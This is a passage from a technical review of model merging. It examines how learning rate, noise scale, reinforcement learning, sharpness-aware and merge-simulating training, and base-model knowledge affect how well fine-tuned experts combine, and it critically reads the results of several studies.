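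The 26.9% probably overstates how badly nearby experts merge. Ji and colleagues chose the best of 5,000 random copies using 200 questions per task, so some of the winners probably scored well by luck and had no real skill for a merge to keep. A network exactly as good as the base would also beat it on both of two unrelated tests about a quarter of the time by chance. Ji and colleagues did not vary the size of the random changes, so we can't tell from the experiment whether closer experts merge better than more distant ones.

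Fine-tuned experts are different because training gives them larger and more reliable gains. But the counterexample also applies to them, and Rahamim and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the size of an update and its mergeability. Stopping early limits how far an expert's weights move but doesn't control how the update affects other tasks.

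## How the training method matters: learning rate, noise and reinforcement learning

Two equally accurate experts can differ in how well they merge, because different training settings lead to different weights. One important difference is the amount of noise in training. Developers usually compute each training step from a small random batch of examples, so the step follows only a rough estimate of the true gradient. *How Does the Optimizer Implicitly Bias the Model Merging Loss Landscape?* (Zhang, Theus and colleagues, 2025) measures how the amount of this noise affects merging.

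### The effective noise scale

Suppose that each batch contains $B$ examples. The random error in the batch's gradient has a variance proportional to $1/B$, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ passes this error on to the weights with a variance proportional to $\eta^2/B$. Moving the weights a given distance along the gradient takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, so the variance that builds up along the way is proportional to $\eta/B$. Momentum adds a fraction $\mu$ of the previous step to each new one. Each gradient then has $1/(1-\mu)$ times as much effect in total, as if the learning rate were that much larger. Together, these give the effective noise scale:

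$$\tilde S=\frac{\eta}{B(1-\mu)} .$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $B=128$ and $\mu=0.9$, the noise scale is about 0.0078. Doubling the learning rate or halving the batch size doubles it, and turning momentum off divides it by ten. The actual noise also depends on how much gradients differ between examples. Data augmentation, such as randomly flipping and cropping images, increases these differences, so the formula is only useful for comparing runs with the same data and augmentation.

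Zhang and colleagues trained the image network ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from random weights. They kept the learning rate constant and saved the network every 20 epochs. They made two copies of each saved version, trained them separately for 30 more epochs with a falling learning rate, and averaged them. They defined the gain as the averaged network's accuracy minus that of a single copy.

The learning rate alone didn't predict the gain. Higher rates reduced it with batches of 16 but increased it with batches of 128 or 256. The results for the different batch sizes roughly followed a single curve when plotted against the noise scale, rising to a peak and then falling. The same pattern appeared in 1,220 merges of DenseNet-121, a deeper network trained on a small version of ImageNet.

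The table shows what happened on CIFAR-100 when only one setting changed.

| Setting | Median gain with more noise | Median gain with less noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 1.2 points (0.2) | 0.2 points (0.01) |
| Batch size | 1.0 point (16) | almost none (256) |
| Momentum | 1.0 point (0.9) | 0.2 points (low or none) |

Single networks reached an accuracy of about 75% at both learning rates, so their accuracy did not predict which ones would average well. The batch-size comparison is harder to interpret because every run lasted 200,000 steps, so the networks with batches of 256 went through the data 16 times as often as those with batches of 16.

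Weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step, had a similar effect, but only in networks with normalisation layers. In these networks, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged and halves the gradient, so each step changes the weights only a quarter as much relative to their size. Weight decay stops the weights from growing, which keeps the steps and their noise from shrinking relative to the weights. On the small version of ImageNet, the median gain was 1.2 points with a weight decay of 0.0005 and 0.5 points with the other values.

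Noisier training also made the activations of the two copies less alike. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this diversity makes averaging more effective, because copies trained with little noise learn nearly the same features and so gain little from being averaged. The networks trained at higher learning rates lay in sharper minima, judged by the largest curvatures of the loss. This fits less well with another popular idea, that noise helps by leading training to flat minima, where the loss curves gently.

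### Learning rates for fine-tuning

The effect was more complicated when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained model, CLIP ViT-B/16, on satellite photographs. They trained it several times at each of seven learning rates, from 0.000001 to 0.0001, and averaged pairs of models trained at the same rate. The gain from averaging rose almost perfectly in line with the learning rate, and was four times as large at the highest rate as at the lowest. But the highest rate also produced the worst single models, and the best averaged models came from a moderate rate of 0.00003.

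They then merged experts on two different tasks, the same satellite photographs and a second collection of aerial scenes. A learning rate of 0.00003 again did best, with a normalised accuracy of 88.0% for TIES and 85.9% for task arithmetic. Experts trained at 0.0001 merged badly with all the others. In a similar test with three tasks, experts trained at high rates did best with a merging coefficient below 0.5 but became unstable above that. We would expect this if high learning rates produce longer updates, which need a smaller coefficient.

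*CABS+* (2026) also reports that merging works best at a moderate learning rate. Merged accuracy peaked at 81.3% with a learning rate of 0.00002 and fell at 0.00005. Accuracy did not track the overlap between the experts' updates, which kept shrinking as the learning rate rose, both before and after the peak. When the number of epochs varied instead, the best merges came after three epochs, where the overlap was also greatest.

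The noise formula comes from a theory of plain gradient descent. Zhang and colleagues tested the combined formula only on networks trained that way from random weights. Their main fine-tuning experiments varied only the learning rate and used AdamW, a version of Adam, which rescales each gradient. These experiments show that the learning rate matters for experts, but they don't test whether changing the batch size or momentum instead would have the effect the formula predicts.

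### Why noise can help when long training hurts

Horoi and colleagues found that longer fine-tuning usually made merges worse. That may seem to conflict with the results above, because a higher learning rate and a longer run can both move the weights further from the base, so one might expect both to do harm.

In most of their tests, however, Zhang and colleagues merged networks trained on the same task and measured the gain over a single network. Differences between these networks are useful because all of the networks serve the same task. When experts have different tasks, a difference may help one task and harm another. The two-task results, which were best at a moderate learning rate and declined steeply at the highest, are closer to what Horoi and colleagues found.

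Training for more steps at a fixed learning rate also doesn't change the noise scale. Horoi and colleagues mostly varied the number of steps, while Zhang and colleagues varied the learning rate and trained each model until it fitted its training data. On the satellite photographs, this took 100 epochs at the lowest rate and 20 at the highest, so the noisier models trained for fewer epochs. A developer could follow both findings by using a moderately high learning rate and stopping early. But these experiments changed the two settings separately, so we don't know how well the combination works.

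### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In supervised fine-tuning, a language model learns to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. Most research on merging has used models trained by supervised fine-tuning, although many recent reasoning models gained their skills through reinforcement learning.

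Ren, Lu and colleagues compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast* (2026). They trained separate experts on maths, code, instruction following, document ranking, and logic puzzles about who is lying. They then merged the experts in pairs and averaged each task's score across all the pairs that included its expert. The table shows the results for TIES.

| Task | Supervised expert | After merging | Reinforcement-learning expert | After merging |
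|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 61.9 | 56.8 | 64.6 | 63.3 |
| Code | 60.5 | 58.0 | 65.6 | 64.3 |
| Instructions | 63.9 | 47.5 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Puzzles | 86.2 | 35.8 | 85.2 | 64.6 |
| Ranking | 52.8 | 51.3 | 55.7 | 53.1 |
| Mean | 65.1 | 49.9 | 72.2 | 67.1 |

Merged models lost 15 points on average relative to the supervised experts and 5 relative to the experts trained by reinforcement learning. (The paper prints the supervised experts' mean as 61.5, which understates the loss.) Most of the difference came from the instruction and puzzle tasks. On ranking, the loss was slightly larger for the reinforcement learning experts. The merging method also mattered. With plain averaging, the reinforcement learning experts' puzzle score fell from 85.2 to 37.8.

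The advantage appeared with three reinforcement-learning algorithms and three base models. With Mistral-Small-3, which has 24 billion weights, TIES merging lowered the mean score on maths, code and instructions from 74.0 to 67.4 for the supervised experts and from 80.5 to 80.4 for the reinforcement-learning experts.

Two other differences between the experts could explain part of this. Supervised training used a learning rate of 0.000005, five times that of reinforcement learning. Ren and colleagues also gave the base model supervised training on maths, code and instructions before reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning experts therefore all started with some skill at these tasks, and merging could not easily remove what they shared. This earlier training did not include the puzzles, where the experts lost the most. The study compares merged scores only with the experts' scores,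 so it doesn't show how much of the gain from reinforcement learning itself survived merging.

### Reinforcement-learning models that merge badly

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Sparsity Curse*. They merged publicly available models, mostly pairs that different developers had trained on maths. The table shows two pairs based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GSM8K contains school maths problems and MATH contains harder ones.

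| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Reinforcement-learning pair, before merging | 87.3 and 90.8 | 72.5 and 80.1 |
| Averaged | 82.4 | 63.0 |
| Merged with TIES | 74.9 | 55.0 |
| Supervised pair, before merging | 86.8 and 86.2 | 71.5 and 45.5 |
| Averaged | 94.2 | 71.9 |
| Merged with TIES | 90.9 | 71.1 |

The merged reinforcement-learning models were worse than both of their parents and even the base model. The supervised pair did much better on GSM8K. On MATH, Wu and colleagues report that averaging gained 13.4 points over the mean of the two parents, but the parents were very unequal, and the gain over the better one was only 0.4 points. A smaller supervised pair, with 1.5 billion weights per model, lost accuracy on MATH under every merging method.

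The scoring also raises doubts. DeepCoder, a model in the study, scored 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on the easier GSM8K, probably because the scoring program could not recognise its answers. Some of the drops in score after merging could likewise come from changes in how the model presents its answers. The study also lists the same MATH score and the same GSM8K score for the averages of two different pairs of models, which suggests an error.

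Even so, large losses are common. Standard methods for merging a maths model with DeepCoder produced models that scored between 9.8% and 16.5% on a programming test, while the two original models scored 32.9% and 36.6%. A model merged with Wu and colleagues' method scored 30.9%. When the two original models had changed a weight in opposite directions, this method kept the change from the model whose outputs were more sensitive to that weight. Much of the loss therefore seems to come from how the standard methods combined the updates.

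Ren and colleagues trained experts on different tasks, using one recipe and one starting point, and then merged them. Wu and colleagues mostly merged models for the same subject from different developers, whose training data, prompts and algorithms may all have differed. They note that supervised and reinforcement-learning models with the same base are hard to find, so they didn't make a controlled comparison. Their results show that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee easy merging, but they don't show that it makes merging harder.

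*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (McClendon, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train three LoRA adapters for the language model Qwen3-8B on tasks in a simulated set of phone apps. One adapter was trained on easy tasks, one on medium tasks, and one on both sets together. Out of 168 test tasks, the jointly trained model completed 27, two merges of the separately trained adapters completed 24 and 26, and those adapters on their own completed 21 and 23. These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. On a finer score that gave credit for partly completed tasks, the merges did worse than joint training, with 0.45 to 0.46 against 0.54. The study used one training run per model and two very similar kinds of task, so it is weak evidence that such merges are safe in general.

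### Small updates, sparsity and near-orthogonality

Ren and colleagues explain the advantage of reinforcement learning mainly by the size of its updates. If $y_s$ is the answer to question $x_s$ and $\pi(y_s\mid x_s)$ is the probability that the model gives it, the two kinds of training add up the same sort of gradients:

$$\Delta\theta_{\text{SFT}}=\eta\sum_s\nabla\log\pi(y_s\mid x_s),\qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{RL}}=\eta\sum_s A_s\nabla\log\pi(y_s\mid x_s).$$

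The answers in the first sum come from a dataset, and the model generates those in the second. $A_s$ is the advantage, the answer's reward minus the average reward for that question. If an answer earns 1 when correct and 0 otherwise, and the model is right with probability $p$, the average size of the advantage is $2p(1-p)$. It is 0.5 when the model is right half the time but only about 0.1 when it is right 95% of the time. The updates therefore shrink as the model learns, which is what "enough" in the paper's title refers to.

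GRPO, the algorithm in most of the experiments, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards. The average size is then $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which falls more slowly, from 1 to 0.44 over the same range. Supervised gradients also shrink as a model becomes more certain of the given answers, so the contrast is less sharp than Ren and colleagues suggest. But the measured lengths of the updates differed greatly:

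| Training | Maths | Code | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, answers from a dataset | 6.50 | 7.75 | 4.83 |
| Supervised, the model's own good answers | 2.36 | 2.17 | 1.70 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

Training on the model's own answers accounts for much of the difference. These answers are already fairly likely under the model, so learning them takes smaller changes to the weights. In maths, the update from reinforcement learning was about an eighth as long as the ordinary supervised one. By the curvature formula, adding it to another expert would raise that expert's loss about a seventieth as much as adding the supervised update, if the two updates pointed the same way. But the lower learning rate probably also shortened the update, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

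Ren and colleagues also moved each expert's weights towards the merged model and, separately, the same distance in a random direction. The random step did little harm to either the supervised or the reinforcement learning expert. The step towards the merged model harmed only the supervised expert. For supervised experts, then, the direction of the update they are merged with matters as well as its length. We can't tell from this test whether reinforcement learning produces less harmful directions, because its steps were probably also much shorter.

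Another possible explanation is sparsity, meaning that most weights don't change at all. In Wu and colleagues' collection, reinforcement learning left between 47% and 86% of the weights unchanged, and supervised fine-tuning left between 2% and 60%. But sparsity may partly result from small updates. The models store each weight to only about two or three significant digits, so a small enough change disappears in rounding.

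Sparsity doesn't prevent interference either. In the merge of the maths model with DeepCoder, 66% of the weights were unchanged in both models and only 1.9% had changed in opposite directions, but the merged model lost most of the programming skill. Sparse updates can also overlap. Balashov (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models*, reports that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with about 20% expected by chance.

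Wu and colleagues blame the failures on a combination of sparsity and near-orthogonality. They found that the updates of two reinforcement-learning models were nearly orthogonal in every layer, and they argue that each model had found its own fragile shortcut. But the updates in McClendon's experiment were also nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.06 to 0.10, and the merged models completed about as many tasks as jointly trained ones. The use of adapters does not fully explain these cosines, since random adapters of the same shape had a cosine below 0.0001 and two checkpoints from the same run had one of about 0.8.

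Near-orthogonality therefore occurs in both good and bad merges. It can make averaging weaken what each expert learned, because neither update reinforces the other. But this weakening alone would only bring the merged model's performance back towards the base model's, and Wu and colleagues' merged models performed worse than the base. Of the three explanations, small updates have the best support, but only for why some reinforcement-learning experts merge well.

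### Sharpness-aware training

Instead of hoping that an expert will merge well, a developer can train it to tolerate merging. Fine-tuning in the tangent space is one way to do this. Lee, Jung and Baik (2025), in *Mitigating Parameter Interference in Model Merging via Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning*, start from what task arithmetic does to expert A. It moves the weights from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_A+d$, where

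$$d=\lambda\sum_{s\ne A}\tau_s-(1-\lambda)\,\tau_A .$$

The ideal would be to minimise A's loss at $\theta_A+d$, but the other task vectors are unknown during training. Lee and colleagues therefore prepare for a harmful step of limited length:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\lVert\varepsilon\rVert\le\rho}L_A(\theta+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\approx\rho\,\frac{\nabla L_A(\theta)}{\lVert\nabla L_A(\theta)\rVert}.$$

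At each training step, the algorithm first moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, returns to the original weights and uses that gradient to update them. This favours weights around which the loss stays low. The version that Lee and colleagues use also allows larger weights to move further.

They fine-tuned two versions of CLIP on eight image tasks. The table shows the average accuracy after merging.

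| Model and merging method | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sharpness-aware |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, averaging | 65.7% | 66.8% |
| ViT-B/32, task arithmetic | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| ViT-B/32, TIES | 74.6% | 75.5% |
| ViT-B/16, averaging | 71.6% | 71.8% |
| ViT-B/16, task arithmetic | 73.4% | 76.8% |
| ViT-B/16, TIES | 77.9% | 80.1% |

Normalised accuracy also rose, so better experts don't explain all the improvement. But the gains are modest, and smaller than the difference between averaging and TIES. Lee and colleagues also combined their method with tangent-space fine-tuning, which raised the score for ViT-B/32 with task arithmetic to 79.4%.

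Flatness helped in these merges, but in Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments the networks that averaged best lay in sharper minima. This may be because the merges had different purposes. A loss that changes slowly helps an expert keep its performance when another task's update is added, whereas two networks trained on the same task can gain from having learned different things.

### Simulating a merge during training

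The uphill step in sharpness-aware training may look nothing like a merge. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SMAT*, imitate the effects of merging more directly, with the objective

$$\tfrac34\,L_A(\theta)+\tfrac14\,\mathbb{E}\Big[L_A\big(\theta_0+\alpha\,m\odot\tau_A+\varepsilon\big)\Big].$$

The first part trains an ordinary expert, and the second trains the expert under simulated merging. For the language models, $\alpha$ shrinks the expert's update by a random factor between 0.2 and 1. The mask $m$ deletes a random half of the changes in the main weight matrices and doubles the rest, as DARE does. The random noise $\varepsilon$ simulates the updates of the other experts. For small noise with variance $\sigma^2$ per weight, averaging over $\varepsilon$ adds about $\tfrac12\sigma^2\,\text{tr}(H_A)$ to the loss, so the noise penalises average curvature.

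Gu and colleagues simulate a merge only every fourth step to save time. They compared SMAT with sharpness-aware training and two other methods on seven language tasks: MergOPT, which adds noise during training, and OrthoReg, which encourages orthogonality within each update matrix. The merged scores in the table are averages over five merging methods, and the last column gives training time relative to ordinary fine-tuning.

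| Model and training | Experts | Merged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, ordinary | 54.4 | 42.0 | 1.00 |
| Llama 1B, sharpness-aware | 55.2 | 44.0 | 2.87 |
| Llama 1B, MergOPT | 56.2 | 44.1 | 1.72 |
| Llama 1B, OrthoReg | 54.4 | 44.7 | 5.69 |
| Llama 1B, SMAT | 56.6 | 45.8 | 1.02 |
| Llama 8B, ordinary | 62.9 | 56.0 | 1.00 |
| Llama 8B, sharpness-aware | 62.1 | 57.0 | 2.68 |
| Llama 8B, MergOPT | 61.2 | 57.2 | 1.54 |
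| Llama 8B, OrthoReg | 58.7 | 57.4 | 11.58 |
| Llama 8B, SMAT | 61.2 | 58.5 | 1.01 |

All of the methods made the experts worse on the larger model, by 0.8 to 4.2 points, but none did on the smaller one. On the larger model, SMAT reduced the gap between experts and merged models from 6.9 to 2.7 points. The merged model improved by 2.5 points, and the other 1.7 points of the reduction came from weaker experts. Someone who also wants to use the experts separately would have to weigh that loss against the gain. On the smaller model, a gap of almost 11 points remained even with SMAT.

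Gu and colleagues also tried three different shapes of random noise, including one chosen to resemble real task vectors, and found broadly similar results. Training with noise added to the weights seems to benefit experts even when the noise doesn't closely match the updates later added to their weights.

### Choosing where each expert may change

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CAMFT*, restrict which parts of the network each expert can change, without altering the training loss. They write the update of each matrix as $UMV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ come from the SVD of the base model's matrix, and train only selected entries of $M$. Before fine-tuning, they compute the gradient for every entry on 500 examples from each task. A large gradient marks an entry as important for that task. An entry has a high conflict score if it is important for several tasks and their gradients disagree.

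Each task may then train a tenth of the entries, with the selection favouring those that are important for the task and low in conflict. If an entry is among the most contested tenth of all entries, only the task with the strongest claim to it may use it.

On seven language tasks with Llama-3.2-1B, the experts averaged 0.557, compared with 0.569 for ordinary full fine-tuning. After merging with TIES, the merged model scored 0.464, compared with 0.418 for full fine-tuning. On Qwen3-4B, the experts scored 0.609, compared with 0.622 for full fine-tuning, and the merged model scored 0.540, compared with 0.487.

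The experts' scores fell only slightly on average, but some fell much more. On Llama, the expert for science questions fell from 0.791 to 0.661, and the expert for summarising meetings fell from 0.649 to 0.530. After merging, the meetings score was 0.474, almost twice the 0.241 from ordinary fine-tuning, but the science score was still lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Most of the average gain came from meetings and one of the two arithmetic tasks.

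Training few entries was not enough by itself. When the same number of entries was chosen at random, the merged model scored 0.376, worse than with ordinary fine-tuning. Choosing entries by importance alone gave 0.395. This also gives reason to doubt that sparsity explains why some reinforcement-learning experts merge well, although a sparse $M$ can still change nearly every weight.

The conflict scores were useful even though they came from gradients at the base model. Hidekel and Raviv found such gradients to be a poor guide to how finished image experts respond to each other's updates. But computing the scores requires examples from every task before training begins. Someone with all the data could instead train one network on everything, and Zhou, Guo and colleagues don't compare their method with that option. CAMFT may therefore be most useful to organisations that can share a few hundred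 examples but not their full datasets.

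## What the base model already knows

Experts trained with identical settings can differ widely in how well they survive merging. Rahamim and colleagues looked for the cause in the updates, the training text and the base model. They found the clearest link with what the base model already knew. An update tended to survive merging if the base model was close to the right answer before fine-tuning.

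### Updates that correct one fact

Their first experiment used PopQA, a set of questions about particular people, places and things. They gave the language model Llama-3.2-3B 1,931 of these questions, each with eight possible answers, and it answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a separate LoRA adapter on the Wikipedia page about the subject of the question. In 639 cases the model then chose the right answer, so each of those 639 adapters corrected one factual error.

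Every adapter changed the same matrix in the same layer, with the same rank, learning rate and number of epochs. Rahamim and colleagues merged each one with 50 others chosen at random, and repeated this five or ten times with new partners. If all the adapters had the same chance of surviving a merge, their scores would be distributed like the number of heads in repeated tosses of one biased coin. The actual distribution was clearly different, so some corrections survive merging more reliably than others.

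To measure how close the base model had been, they took the probability it gave to its preferred answer and subtracted the probability it gave to the correct one:

$$g=p_{\text{preferred}}-p_{\text{correct}} .$$

On average, this gap was smaller for adapters with higher mergeability scores. Fine-tuning had also raised the probability of the correct answer more for those adapters. The gap was also linked to mergeability in a second model, Qwen-2.5-3B. The link held there for rank-8 adapters and for full fine-tuning, but was weaker at rank 256.

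These trends are averages over groups of adapters with similar scores, so we can't tell from them how well the gap predicts what will happen to a single adapter. A related measure, the correct answer's rank among the base model's eight options, was less regular. It usually improved as the adapter's score rose, but it was worse again for the adapters that survived every merge.

### Why a near miss might survive

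A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not part of the study, shows why the gap could matter. Suppose that the base model misses the correct answer by $g$ and the expert wins by $h$, meaning that the expert gives the correct answer a probability $h$ higher than that of any other. Suppose also that merging shrinks the expert's update to a fraction $\alpha$ of its size, and that the margin changes in proportion. The merged model's margin is then

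$$-g+\alpha(g+h),$$

and the correct answer survives when

$$\alpha>\frac{g}{g+h}.$$

If $g=0.1$ and $h=0.5$, the answer survives as long as $\alpha$ is above 0.17. If $g=0.4$ and $h=0.2$, it survives only if $\alpha$ is above 0.67. Fine-tuning moved the margin by 0.6 in both cases, but the first update can be scaled down by over four-fifths before the answer is lost, and the second by only a third.

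Real probabilities don't change linearly, and the calculation ignores the other experts. If their updates lower the margin by a further 0.1, the two thresholds rise to 0.33 and 0.83. Their updates could also raise the margin, which is a problem for the experiment because the other 50 adapters might correct an answer that the base model almost got right, without any help from the question's own adapter.

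The results for plain averaging give some reason to suspect this. Averaging 51 adapters leaves each with about 2% of its original strength. By the formula, an expert that wins by 0.5 would then keep its answer only if the base had missed by less than 0.01. Yet when Rahamim and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen, plain averaging produced more adapters with a perfect score than either TIES or KnOTS. They suggest that methods that resolve conflicts give up some perfect scores for better merging overall. Another possibility is that the adapters all learned from Wikipedia pages in the same way and so share a change, which averaging preserves and which affects many questions at once.

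Repeating the merges without the adapter under test would show how often the model still answers that adapter's question correctly. Rahamim and colleagues report no such control. Questions the base model almost gets right would probably benefit most from any help the other adapters give, so that help could produce part of the link between the gap and the score.

The link also disappeared when they merged the Qwen adapters by plain averaging. They attribute this to having few adapters with scores between 0 and 1, which makes the trend hard to measure. The link did appear when they averaged fully fine-tuned models and when they merged adapters with TIES.

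In merges of only about five adapters, those with higher scores did not reliably do better. The expected pattern appeared as the merges grew, so scores from merges of 51 adapters may be of little use for predicting how well two or three will merge.

### Updates that teach a whole task

The second experiment used Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection of adapters for the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different language task. Rahamim and colleagues kept the 81 adapters that reached at least 99% accuracy on their own tasks. They merged each one with ten others and repeated this five times. Adapters with higher scores belonged to tasks on which the base model had been more accurate. The pattern remained when they lowered the 99% threshold.

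The score here is accuracy after merging, so a task the base model could already do gets a high score even if the merge erases the fine-tuning update for that task.

The same thing happens if all updates survive equally well. Take three experts with 99% accuracy, and let merging keep exactly 30% of each one's gain:

| Base accuracy | Share of gain kept | Accuracy after merging | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
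| 20% | 30% | 44% | 55 points |
| 50% | 30% | 65% | 34 points |
| 80% | 30% | 86% | 13 points |

The score rises with base accuracy even though merging preserved all the updates equally well. Rahamim and colleagues also plotted the accuracy lost in merging, which was generally smaller for tasks on which the base model was more accurate. The last column shows that this measure has the same problem.

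The experiment supports the prediction that a merged model will usually do better on tasks its base model could already do. It doesn't show that the updates for those tasks are more robust. Testing that would require checking whether tasks with higher base accuracy keep a larger share of their fine-tuning gains after merging.

PopQA largely avoids the difficulty because the base model got every question wrong, although the other adapters might still correct some answers. The evidence that base knowledge helps an update survive merging therefore comes mainly from the 639 single facts.

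### The size of the update and the training text

Rahamim and colleagues also tested whether larger updates merge worse. For the PopQA adapters, they measured the norm of each update, which is its overall size, and its largest singular value, which is the strength of its strongest direction. The rank correlations with mergeability were 0.10 and 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that the two put the adapters in the same order. (The paper's average singular values are larger than its average norms, which is impossible for the same matrices. The two columns probably use different scales, which would not affect a rank correlation.)

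The experiment could have missed an effect of update size, because identical training produced updates of similar size. The average norm ranged only from 14.7 to 15.3 across groups of adapters with different scores, and was highest for the adapters that survived every merge.

The task adapters varied more. Those with scores below 0.2 had an average norm of 1.15, compared with 0.57 to 0.73 in the other groups, and their largest singular values were also clearly higher. There was no trend above a score of 0.2. Very large updates may merge badly, as the curvature formula suggests. But a task the base model can't do probably needs a larger update, and it will also score low if merging weakens that update. The comparison can't separate these two explanations.

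Rahamim and colleagues measured the perplexity of the training text, which is higher when the text is harder for the base model to predict. For single facts, neither perplexity nor text length was clearly related to mergeability. For whole tasks, adapters with higher mergeability scores had trained on longer, more predictable texts. They point out that the task adapters trained on examples in the same format as the test, whereas a Wikipedia page looks nothing like a multiple-choice question. Low perplexity on the task examples may therefore be another sign that the base model already knew the task.

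### Giving weak tasks more weight

If updates for unfamiliar tasks suffer most in a merge, giving them more weight should help. Rahamim and colleagues calculate the weight of expert $i$ from the base model's accuracy $b_i$ on its task:

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big((1-b_i)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_j\exp\big((1-b_j)/\kappa\big)} .$$

The merged update is the sum of the experts' updates multiplied by these weights. The weights are very unequal when $\kappa$ is small and approach a plain average as it grows. For example, suppose the base scores 20% on two tasks and 90% on two others. With $\kappa=0.5$, the unfamiliar tasks get weights of about 40% each and the familiar ones about 10% each, compared with 25% each in a plain average.

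The test was a single merge of four adapters from Lots-of-LoRAs, two for tasks on which the base model had low accuracy and two for tasks on which it had high accuracy. On the low-accuracy tasks, the weights preserved more of the experts' performance than plain averaging did. Accuracy fell slightly on one of the high-accuracy tasks and did not fall on the other.

Rahamim and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept. They compared the weights only with a plain average, so we don't know whether the method would beat a coefficient tuned for each task. The method also needs labelled examples to measure the base model's accuracy.

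The method could work even if all updates were equally robust. If the base model already scores 90% on a task, losing that task's update can lower the score by at most about ten points, so shifting weight to other tasks' updates does little harm. The weighting is therefore sensible in practice, but its success is not further evidence that base knowledge protects an update.

### Larger and better-trained base models

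If merging works better when the base model already knows most of a task, stronger base models should be better starting points. In *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024) tested this with PaLM-2, a family of Google language models. They used four sizes, from 1 to 64 billion weights, and two versions of each. One version was only pretrained, and the other was also instruction-tuned, meaning it was trained further on many tasks phrased as instructions.

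They fully fine-tuned every version on eight kinds of task, such as summarising and recognising paraphrases, none of which was in the instruction data. They then merged two, four, six or eight of the resulting experts. The table shows the normalised performance of merges of all eight.

| Weights | Pretrained, averaging | Pretrained, task arithmetic | Instruction-tuned, averaging | Instruction-tuned, task arithmetic |
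|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| 8 billion | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 24 billion | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| 64 billion | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Instruction tuning mattered more than model size. Merges based on the smallest instruction-tuned model did better than those based on the largest pretrained one. Larger models usually did better too, although the score for averaging instruction-tuned experts dipped to 0.77 at 24 billion parameters. At 64 billion, the four methods in the study no longer differed for instruction-tuned experts, all scoring 0.93.

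Yadav, Vu and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning increases weight disentanglement, so that updates for different tasks affect different inputs, but they did not measure disentanglement. A simpler explanation for part of the difference in merging results is that instruction-tuned models can do more of the tasks without any update. They do not report how the base models scored on the experts' tasks, so we can't calculate what share of the experts' improvement over the base models remains after merging.

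The quality of the experts also affects these figures. Yadav, Vu and colleagues trained one pretrained model with 24 billion weights jointly on all eight tasks, and it scored 1.20 on the same scale. The separate experts were therefore weaker than they could have been, which inflates the scores of merges built from them.

In the study, models made by merging eight instruction-tuned experts with task arithmetic scored between 3% and 18% higher than the base model on tasks that none of the experts had learned, so the experts' updates still had an effect after merging. But the improvement was largest at 24 billion weights, not at 64 billion.

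*MergeBench* (He, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar comparison on two families of open models, Gemma-2 and Llama-3, with experts in maths, code, instruction following, several languages, and safety. The table gives the normalised performance of task arithmetic as a percentage.

| Base model | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, pretrained (2B and 9B) | 70.3 | 91.1 |
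| Gemma-2, instruction-tuned (2B and 9B) | 89.9 | 104.6 |
| Llama-3, pretrained (3B and 8B) | 72.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama-3, instruction-tuned (3B and 8B) | 93.9 | 90.0 |

A value above 100 means the merged model outscored the experts on average. He et al. conclude that merging works better on stronger bases. They suggest that small models have too little capacity to keep tasks apart, and that experts from an instruction-tuned base stay closer together because they share a longer period of training.

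The last row is an exception. The instruction-tuned Llama with 3 billion weights beat the one with 8 billion under all nine methods and variants in the benchmark. He and colleagues also trained the two sizes differently. They used a learning rate five times as high for the larger models, and only the larger models' maths experts received reinforcement learning after supervised training. Both differences can affect merging, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

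### Do larger models keep more of the gain?

We can't answer this from normalised accuracy, because the base model's own score rises with size. For eight image tasks, Crisostomi gives normalised accuracies of 54.8%, 60.6% and 69.2% for three sizes of base model with no update. *ACE-Merging* (2026), which proposes a data-free merging method, reports nearly the same raw accuracies for the base versions of ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14.

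The larger image model still seems to keep more of the gain. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues reached 71.4% on ViT-B/32 and 85.1% on ViT-L/14 with task arithmetic. Combined with Crisostomi's accuracies for the base models and experts, these results imply that the merged models keep about 55% and 69% of the gain. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate training runs.

For language models, *Are we Merging the Right Models?* provides the necessary scores for three sizes of Qwen 3.5. The table shows its maths results with task arithmetic. The first five columns of results use the experts with the lowest loss on held-out data. The last column uses experts trained for a quarter as long, which gave the best merged maths score at every size. Its gain is still measured against the fully trained experts.

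| Weights | Base | Expert | Merged | Normalised accuracy | Share of gain kept | Share with shorter training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 10.5 | 38.2 | 24.3 | 0.64 | 50% | 65% |
| 2 billion | 21.8 | 52.9 | 32.9 | 0.62 | 36% | 68% |
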